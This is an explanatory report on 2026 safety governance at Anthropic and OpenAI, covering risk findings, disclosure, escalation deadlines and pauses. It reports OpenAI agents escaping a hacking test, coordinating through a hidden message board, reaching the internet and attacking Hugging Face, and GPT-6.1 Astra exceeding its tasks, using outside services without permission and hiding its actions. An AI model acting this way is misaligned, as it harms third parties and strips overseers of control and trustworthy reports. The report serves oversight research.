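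The finding that Astra was Critical required stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI at first limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, described the model's abilities to reporters. That does not mean she made the decision, which under the Preparedness Framework fell to the chief executive or a designee. The company released Astra two days later and repeated the Critical finding in its *Safety overview* (2026).

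### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

The determination Anthropic reported in its November 2026 securities filing is harder to define precisely because it concerned the company's rate of progress and future models, not an existing model.

Anthropic had come close to this finding in August. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic considered the threshold unmet in that month's Risk Report but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. In the public version, Anthropic said only that the acceleration was below the threshold of a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private version.

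Both statements are accurate, but they leave very different impressions. Anthropic gives an 81-fold gain as an example of a year at double the pace. At 1.97 times the pace, the gain would be about 76-fold. A reader told only "less than 2" could not know how close the factor was to 2. METR thought that the public version understated the acceleration, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

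The measurement is also very uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR later estimated capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Because the range extends well below and above 2, it would have been fair to say in August that a doubling "cannot be ruled out". If Anthropic had treated this threshold as it treated the biological one in 2025, it could have applied the planned measures in August.

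Anthropic had a sound reason for relying on forecasts in November. Evidence of faster progress appears only after the research that caused it, so a company that waits for proof will act late. In an earlier version of the filing, on 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had "in the past not identified" a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen, and Anthropic did not disclose which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

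What the finding set off is less clear than the finding itself. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, states that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP. The part in question is most likely the set of measures that Anthropic plans for this threshold:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
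- logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models
- systematic checks of whether its models have dangerous aims, including study of their internal workings
- internal attacks on its safeguards that find more weaknesses than its public reward programmes do
- Risk Reports on all of this, with outside review

None of these measures requires Anthropic to stop training or releasing models, and at least one was largely in place already. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached its goal for internal attacks on the classifiers that guard against biological and chemical weapons on 6 October. In the November filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, which suggests that it had not decided what the other measures would involve.

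The RSP's rule on delay when Anthropic is clearly in the lead could have larger effects. A finding based on future models could satisfy the part of the rule about Anthropic's own models, but the company has not announced that it has the required evidence about competitors. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Amodei announced a pause in general releases of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The measures planned for the threshold do not call for such a pause, so it is safer to treat the pause as a separate decision.

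Anthropic did not name the people who made the November determination. The RSP says only that "we" determine whether the threshold is met. The chief executive and the RSO are the most likely decision-makers, given their other duties. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so for a time the main public record of this major safety finding was a document written for prospective investors.

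### What each record contains

The four determinations appear in several kinds of document, which differ in timing and readership.

| Record | When the company writes it | Who can read it in full | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reports on capabilities and safeguards | Before a decision on a model | The Safety Advisory Group and the leadership | No duty to pass on a minority view |
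| System card | At a model's release | Everyone | Left to the company |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Every three to six months | At least 200 employees, the board, the LTBT and formal outside reviewers; the public gets a redacted version | Internal feedback goes to the board and the LTBT |
| Securities filing | Before a share sale, with amendments | Everyone | None required |

System cards mainly describe what a model can do and how it behaves, and they come out just before people start using it. A Risk Report also covers security and safeguards, and it gives each danger an overall rating, so readers can easily see when a rating changes. In August, for example, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger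 "Model 2"* (2026). But a Risk Report may come out months after a model it covers is released, too late to affect the decision to release it.

A system card can include an outside assessment before release, though much of the evidence behind it may come from the developer. METR (2026) contributed an assessment to the card for Claude Mythos 5.1. The assessment drew mainly on Anthropic's scores for 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and what METR already knew about earlier models. METR also ran a few tests over ten working days. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version.

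### Who sees the unredacted version

Since July 2026, at least 200 Anthropic employees have received the company's full Risk Reports, which they can compare with the public version. Anthropic must disclose every cut it makes for the public version and aims to give a brief reason for each.

Even the full text leaves out much of the evidence. The February section on automated research contained no redactions that Anthropic asked METR to assess, but it only summarized the internal tests, monitoring and survey it relied on. The unredacted report did not include the wording of the survey's answers, which METR learned because Anthropic sent it the questions separately.

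Outside reviewers have had more access in some cases, on varying terms. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the Opus 4.6 Sabotage Risk Report to review, which included five passages missing from the public version (METR, 2026). Anthropic could veto publication of METR's spring review of automated research and of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it did not veto or redact either one.

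METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the reviewers could state their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see what is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what that evidence shows.

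The LTBT could also have requested a formal outside review of the August report, but it had not done so when Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged it to request one next time.

### Whether anyone records dissent

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises to publish objections from staff. Under Anthropic's RSP, the feedback that reaches the company's directors and trustees does not have to name the people who disagreed, and the chief executive and the RSO do not have to explain why they rejected an objection.

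The Opus 4.6 survey shows how disagreement can be lost when a finding is summarized in another document. The system card mentioned that five people, almost a third of the staff surveyed, had first given a different answer. The Risk Report's summary said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. A trustee who read only that summary would have seen a unanimous result, with no sign of the initial disagreement.

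Anthropic has published internal criticism before. In October 2025 it released a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, along with a review by its own staff and an outside review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). If it did the same with every Risk Report, readers could see which objections the company had heard before it decided, and executives would have a stronger reason to answer them.

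## When must a problem be passed upward, and how fast?

A written objection is of little use if it reaches the board after the company has acted. How fast information must travel depends on why someone is passing it on:

- Escalation sends a finding about risk to someone who can decide what to do about it.
- Notice tells a person or body about a decision that others have already made.
- Incident reporting tells managers, and sometimes a government, that something has gone wrong.

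Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set almost no deadlines for escalation. Most of the deadlines with a number attached govern what the companies tell outsiders.

### Findings that need a decision

Anthropic's specialists pass their findings upward in the draft of each Risk Report. If a test gives a worrying result between reports, the specialists would presumably tell the RSO that day, but the RSP does not require it.

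OpenAI sets no deadline for staff to report to the SAG or for the SAG to make its recommendation to the chief executive. OpenAI has a fast track for emergencies, in which the SAG handles reports "urgently", but it does not specify how many hours that means or give the SSC a role. The fast track also helps only if somebody first recognises that the risk is severe.

Google does not appear to limit the time between an alert and a response plan, or between the plan and a decision by its governance function.

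Slow escalation does less harm before a release that needs approval, because the company has to wait for the answer and so has a reason to hurry. A deadline would help most during training, testing and internal use, which can continue while the question is pending.

### Notice of decisions already made

Anthropic's chief executive and RSO must share an approved Risk Report "promptly" with the board and the LTBT. "Promptly" could mean the same afternoon or three weeks later. A delay also holds up any formal outside review, because the reviewers must receive the report within a week after the board and the LTBT get it.

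Anthropic has a firmer limit for models that only its staff use. It must publish an analysis within 30 days, but the 30 days start when it determines that the risks are significantly greater. Suppose staff start using Heron, the invented model, on 1 March. Tests on 10 March suggest that it might sabotage research, and the company debates the results until 20 April, when it determines that the risk is significantly greater. The analysis is due on 20 May, 80 days after staff began using the model. The rule covers risks from misalignment and automated research but not biological risks, and it does not require Anthropic to tell the board or the LTBT before the public.

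If Anthropic departs from a safeguard it described in a Risk Report, it generally reports the change in the next report, which may be up to six months away.

OpenAI has promised to brief its Safety and Security Committee on major releases but has not said how long beforehand. Under its governance framework, OpenAI updates its safety report on a model sold in the EU if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a serious incident, has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. It checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. There is no deadline for finishing an update.

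### Incidents and the law

OpenAI has separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. Under the safety plan, staff judge whether an event qualifies as an incident and how severe it is, then notify "appropriate internal teams". OpenAI's governance framework does not specify whether those teams include the SAG, or at what severity the chief executive or the SSC must be told.

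Anthropic handles legal reporting in documents separate from the RSP. The RSP's rule for telling the board covers only confirmed breaches of the policy that involve a material safety risk, and the deadline is again "promptly".

The legal deadlines are more exact. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours to report a safety incident. Under the EU's code of practice, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm and is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

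These deadlines start running only when a company learns of an incident, so a company that fails to notice an incident has not yet missed a deadline. The reports go to governments, so a company could file on time without having told its own safety committee.

In the table, quotation marks show wording that sets no measurable limit.

| Rule | Trigger | Who tells whom | Deadline | What is left open |
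|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Escalation** | | | | |
| Anthropic | A Risk Report is due | Specialists tell the chief executive and RSO | Every 3–6 months | Findings between reports |
| OpenAI, normal route | Test results on a covered model | Staff tell the SAG, which advises the chief executive | None | How long each step may take |
| OpenAI, fast track | A severe risk develops rapidly | The SAG and its chair tell the chief executive | "Urgently" | Hours or days; whether the SSC hears |
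| Google | A model reaches an alert threshold | Assessors prepare a plan; the governance function decides on release | None apparent | Who must hear, and when |
| **Notice** | | | | |
| Anthropic, Risk Report | The two executives approve it | They tell the board and LTBT | "Promptly" | Whether the company may act first |
| Anthropic, internal model | A determination of significantly greater risk | The company tells the public | 30 days | How long the determination may take |
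| OpenAI, major release | A planned release | Executives brief the SSC | None | How long before release |
| OpenAI, governance framework | A material change | The company tells the SSC, the Irish board and the public | 30 days to publish | When the two boards hear |
| Google | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent | Whether directors hear at all |
| **Incidents** | | | | |
| Anthropic, RSP | A confirmed breach with a material safety risk | The company tells the board | "Promptly" | How long confirmation may take |
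| OpenAI | A possible AI safety incident | Responders tell "appropriate" teams | None published | Which teams, and when leaders hear |
| Google | Not specified | An escalation procedure exists | None apparent | The steps and recipients |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The developer tells California | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | When a suspicion counts as discovery |
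| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | The developer tells New York | 72 hours | Whether directors hear |
| EU code of practice | A serious incident | The developer tells the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Whether directors hear |

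### Three warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had first broken out of an isolated test environment. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The agents had been using a shared software store as an unauthorised message board and as a way onto the internet.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August 2026, gives the most detailed account of what staff knew. It describes three occasions before the breach when people at the company saw signs of trouble.

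In late May, more than six weeks before the breach, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom the team told.

On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the software store as a message board and to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. They may have thought network scanning was normal in a hacking test, but OpenAI has not published their reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticised the company's report for containing essentially no employee reasoning.

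The warning on 5 July did reach leaders. The store had failed late the night before, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They opened a security incident, took the store offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

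OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains the decision to restart the tests by saying that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to the leaders responsible" for the response on 5 July. A team had seen the board in May, and on-call staff had described it eight days earlier, but this information had not reached the people deciding whether to restart. OpenAI does not name those people or say whether anyone outside the security response had to agree.

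The way OpenAI classified the problem may have contributed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* admits that the company first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue". A security team that finds a compromised server will naturally repair it, whereas an alignment team might have asked why models that were supposed to work separately were cooperating, and whether they would do it again after the repair. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incident.

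### After the breach

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents took control of one of the underlying machines in OpenAI's research environment. On 20 July, after the two companies compared evidence, OpenAI concluded that its models were probably behind the attack. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

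If the incident was reportable and the deadlines ran from 20 July, OpenAI had until 25 July to report it under the EU code's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches, and until 4 August under California's SB 53. It is unclear whether either rule applied. Most of SB 53's categories of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, though one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. OpenAI's technical report gives no date for any report to a regulator.

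### Were the SAG, the chief executive and the SSC told in time?

No published evidence shows that any of them knew of the warnings before 11 July. They probably did not have complete information, since, according to OpenAI, even the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not. They could have heard about the May observations another way, but OpenAI does not address this. Not For Private Gain could not determine whether the SSC knew of the warnings by then either.

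What each of them learned afterwards is clearer for the SSC than for the others.

The SSC knew by 21 July at the latest, when OpenAI (2026) said in a notice that it was regularly briefing the committee on new restrictions in its research systems and their effects. By then it was too late to protect Hugging Face, but the committee could still influence what followed. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that by 24 July the company was saying the committee had oversight of its review of the incident. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. It has not said whether the SSC asked for this, or whether the briefings covered the warnings in May and June.

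The chief executive probably also knew by 21 July, since the company was about to admit publicly to an attack on another business. This is an inference, because OpenAI says only that teams reported "regularly" to "executive leadership" once they had identified the scope of the activity, and gives no names or dates.

The evidence is thinnest for the SAG. On 28 July, OpenAI said it would review the incident with the SAG and the SSC once its inquiry was complete. In the August report, it said the investigation and the fixes had been "subject to review" through its safety governance processes, and described the SAG's role in general terms. OpenAI did not say when the SAG first heard of the incident or what the group recommended. If the SAG had to wait for the finished inquiry, it could not have advised on the most urgent decisions, such as which models to shut down and when to restart tests.

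The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, does not fill these gaps. It mainly covered the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, a period OpenAI had chosen, according to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. That period starts on the day the tests resumed and ends six days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them, so it leaves out all three warnings and nearly everything OpenAI's managers did in response. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, objected that the investigators could answer only a fixed list of seven questions. Another pointed out that OpenAI had invited them back twice when their first two days proved too short. But more time on the same questions would not have shown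 who told whom.

### OpenAI's new 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity, and it pages someone at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

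OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But on-call staff had received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the test continue. The more important change is therefore that OpenAI now expects them to pause when in doubt. On 27 June the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so they could not have dismissed the alert as false, and under the new rule OpenAI would have expected them to pause the run.

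OpenAI also plans to define which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. A rule on restarts would cover the decision of 7 July. OpenAI did not say in its August plan who would hold these powers, or how soon the SAG, the chief executive and the SSC would have to hear of a serious alert. Even if responders paused a dangerous test within the hour, the SSC might not learn of it for weeks.

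## When has a developer held a model back, and who made the call?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed models or paused work on them for safety reasons, and OpenAI cancelled one release. The companies have explained why they acted, but have disclosed much less about who recommended and who made each decision.

### Anthropic's four-month wait with Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which are strong at hacking, in February 2026. It did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against cyber misuse. In the meantime, Anthropic shared them with just a few partners, for defensive security work.

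Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that this account comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave it in October in reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Amodei listed the delay among nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. He estimated that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", but gave no figure for lost revenue.

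The delay gave defenders a head start, though probably a short one. By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic restricted outside access to the models, but there is no sign that it stopped its own staff from using them.

Soon after the June release, Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide following a US government export control order, according to iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. Fortune (2026) reported that the suspension lasted several weeks, and that OpenAI also had to delay GPT-5.6's full rollout because of officials' concerns. Government officials prompted both delays, so neither shows whether a company's own safety process works.

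### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach in July had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August, the company said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it tightened and tested its research environments. Its largest planned run was still on hold, though smaller runs and evaluations continued. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* links these measures to the breach and to signs that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities.

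Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

Anthropic disclosed a similar pause on 1 September. After its own models took unauthorised actions in cybersecurity tests, it suspended the riskier reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks, along with some of the tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of this training had resumed by that date, but some environments still needed manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic had previously argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safeguards.

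The evidence for OpenAI's September pause is thinner. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026) provides AI-written summaries of a report in The Verge. According to one summary, OpenAI halted all training and evaluation of its top models from 20 September, and all use of them with tools, after a model escaped its test environment and reached the internet. If that is accurate, this pause restricted internal use far more than the August one did. OpenAI still sold new models, releasing GPT-6 Sol and Luna at about the same time, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

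### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had found to be Critical for cybersecurity. The Wall Street Journal had reported the cancellation earlier that day. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

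OpenAI shelved its newest model, which Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain said that in internal tests, the model went beyond its assigned tasks and used outside services without asking permission. According to Jain, it also tried to hide what it had or had not done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than the previous model in both respects.

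OpenAI lost a major launch, one day before a developer conference where it might have announced the model. But customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. The faults would also have made GPT-6.1 a worse product. Its main selling point was that it could do more work without supervision, which would be of little use to customers who could not trust its reports of what it had done. Safety and commercial interest therefore at least partly favored the same decision, so this is a weak test of what OpenAI would do if they conflicted.

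Despite the cancellation, OpenAI planned to use the same base model for further research, according to *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a short note on the Journal's report. Jain said the company wanted development to be safe inside OpenAI as well as after release, but it is unclear what limits applied to staff who worked with the rejected model.

### Anthropic's pause on general releases

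On 30 November Amodei announced two delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, which delayed some launches, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It had also postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. The "at least six weeks" in many headlines refers only to the pretraining delay.

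*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic had decided that training the next generation required better alignment and security than it had at the time. Anthropic was judging its own readiness, whereas OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 because of faults in a finished model.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be almost half its lead. The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. The delay probably hurts immediate sales less than Anthropic's position in the race. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that existing models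 remained available, and Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier.

Anthropic can still use models internally during the pause on releases. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. After that, Anthropic may use the unreleased model to help build its successor. A long pause on releases could therefore widen the gap between the models Anthropic has and those outsiders can examine.

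### Required or voluntary?

A halt is required if the framework obliges the company to stop after a particular finding until it meets a condition. A halt is voluntary if the company's leaders could have gone ahead without breaking the framework, and they can end it when they like. The table applies this distinction to each case.

| Case | Did the framework require it? | Who spoke for the decision | Who made it |
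|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos-class models, February to June | Apparently not | Amodei | Not public |
| OpenAI's August pause | Partly, for work on Astra | Altman | Not public |
| OpenAI's September pause | Unclear | Unclear | Not public |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Possibly | Jain | Not public |
| Anthropic's pause on general releases | Apparently not | Amodei | Not public |

The August restrictions on Astra come closest to a required halt. OpenAI suspected that Astra was a Critical model, and its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of such models. The pause also covered other models, apparently by OpenAI's choice.

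GPT-6.1 is harder to classify. If it was as good at hacking as its predecessor, the framework required OpenAI to show that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. This would be harder to show for a model that hides its actions, so the framework may have ruled out the release. But it is unclear whether the standard Jain mentioned comes from the framework or is a separate company one.

Anthropic's delays look voluntary. It held Mythos back because of the danger of cyberattacks, whereas the main capability thresholds in the RSP concern biological weapons and automated research. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the steps announced in November as "voluntary and unilateral". Anthropic has not announced that the RSP's rule on delay by a clear leader applies.

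Voluntary restraint can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when the framework was written, but the company decides when it has done enough. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic could extend the training delay "if we are not satisfied" with its progress by January. Anthropic could also decide in January that it was satisfied, and outsiders would have little basis for disagreeing.

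Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer's training pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. OpenAI had argued in June that no single company should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

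### Safety or publicity?

Some people suspect that the companies pause for other reasons. Nolan wrote in September that the two appeared to be competing to look the most attuned to safety while both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The shares rose about 7% at the market open when Amodei announced the delays eleven days later, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

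A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". The commenter suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be about to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Yicai quoted similar doubts about OpenAI's August pause. Some people saw it as marketing, and one suggested that other laboratories might use safety pauses to explain away disappointing training runs. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a pause was made for safety or for one of these other reasons.

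Amodei answers that the delays were costly and that Anthropic chose them before anything went wrong. He also does not consider wanting a good reputation a suspect motive. His "Race to the Top" strategy relies on responsible companies attracting staff and customers, so that competitors copy them. When new recruits chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down.

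OpenAI said it had paused so that its security, alignment and monitoring could keep pace with its models. It promised a technical report on what it had learned, and eight days later it published one on the Hugging Face breach. The company had commercial reasons not to slow down. Yicai cited reports that investors were disappointed with its second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, when Anthropic had announced more than $11.5 billion. This makes it less likely that OpenAI paused purely for publicity, but it could still have paused because a training run was going badly.

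Zvi Mowshowitz is sceptical of Anthropic's strategy but does not dismiss its record. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he writes that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. Neither his assessment nor the rise in the share price shows why Amodei ordered or accepted the delay, though the rise suggests that investors were not alarmed by it.

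It is easier to check whether a developer really paused than why it did. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. If they could see Anthropic's training schedule and use of computing power, they could confirm that a pause had taken place.

### Would the chief executive have lost an argument?

These cases are good evidence that a company's internal process can stop a release. GPT-6.1 is the clearest example, because OpenAI found faults in testing and cancelled the launch before any customer had the model.

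Amodei publicly defended both of Anthropic's delays, and Altman defended OpenAI's August pause. There is no sign that Altman wanted to release GPT-6.1 over the objections of Jain or the Safety Advisory Group. These cases are not evidence that a safety body could have stopped a release the chief executive wanted, because a safety chief who can only advise gets the same result as one with a veto when everyone agrees.

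The written rules do not show who made these decisions. Altman had the final say on GPT-6.1 unless he delegated it, and Jain may have recommended the cancellation or only explained it afterwards. Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed what the Responsible Scaling Officer advised in either case, or whether the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust took part.

Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested a delay, but this does not supply the missing evidence, because nobody has publicly linked those requests to these cases. A dated record of what the SAG recommended on GPT-6.1, and whether Altman still planned to release the model at that point, would be more useful. If OpenAI published one, readers could see whether the group had changed his mind, but not whether anyone could overrule him. To show that, the record would have to include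 a model being held back over his objection.

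## When have safety bodies been bypassed, overruled or reorganized?

A record of the opposite case would be just as useful: a safety body formally advises against a release, and the chief executive goes ahead anyway. None of the best-known disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic has produced one. In those disputes, safety bodies lost influence in other ways:

- Bypassing: the company or a partner goes ahead without a review that its own procedure requires.
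- Rushing: the reviewers do their work, but with too little time to do it well.
- Reorganizing: the company closes the body, divides its work or replaces its leaders.
- Changing the rule: the company keeps the body but loosens the rule it applies.

Only bypassing necessarily breaks a rule. A company can do any of the others within its own policy, and sometimes for good reasons.

### The safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft

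Before OpenAI created its Safety Advisory Group, it had a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft to review new models before release. Three disputes from 2022 and 2023 concern whether models or features went through the board.

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that the safety board had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's Firing* (2025) reports that she found out by asking for the documents. If this account is right, Altman misinformed the directors, but that doesn't show that OpenAI released the other two enhancements without approval.

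The test in India is a clearer case of bypassing, though Microsoft ran it. TBPN Digest reports that the company tested the unreleased GPT-4 there without formal approval from the safety board. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* reports that Altman did not share this information and that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations, though it is unclear which allegations the lawyer meant.

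Microsoft's account of its tests in India has changed. In 2023, a spokesperson said in Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* that the company had begun testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" there in late 2020. That statement does not settle whether later tests used GPT-4. In June 2024, Microsoft at first denied to The New York Times that any had. It then confirmed that some small tests had used an early version of GPT-4 before the safety board reviewed them. Microsoft had little reason to admit this if it were untrue, so the bypass in India is fairly well established.

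### Sworn testimony about GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. The dispute over its review came up in a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, who accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit purpose.

In May 2026, the court watched a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and testified that what Kwon said and what Altman said "were not the same thing", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

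The other witnesses add less evidence than their number suggests. Ilya Sutskever had described the episode in a 52-page memo to OpenAI's independent directors before they removed Altman. In his deposition of October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said that the screenshots in that part of the memo all came from Murati and that he had never asked Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. At the time, he thought he knew Altman's position on the review, but he later realised that he knew it only second-hand.

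Tasha McCauley, another former director, also testified that Altman had been dishonest about the model. A news account reposted on SarkariForms says she described a launch in India, so it may have confused GPT-4 Turbo with Microsoft's earlier test. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer asked an expert witness named Schizer to assume that a chief executive had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that none was needed. Schizer said a board could not accept that.

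So there is one first-hand witness to what Altman said, and no first-hand evidence that the model skipped its review. TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, a short news digest, reports that Murati made sure the model went through the safety board anyway. If so, Altman gave her wrong information about the review, but nobody bypassed it. Kwon's account would help show whether Altman misunderstood the legal advice or misrepresented it.

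The trial did not settle the question. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims about the company's shift towards making money, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

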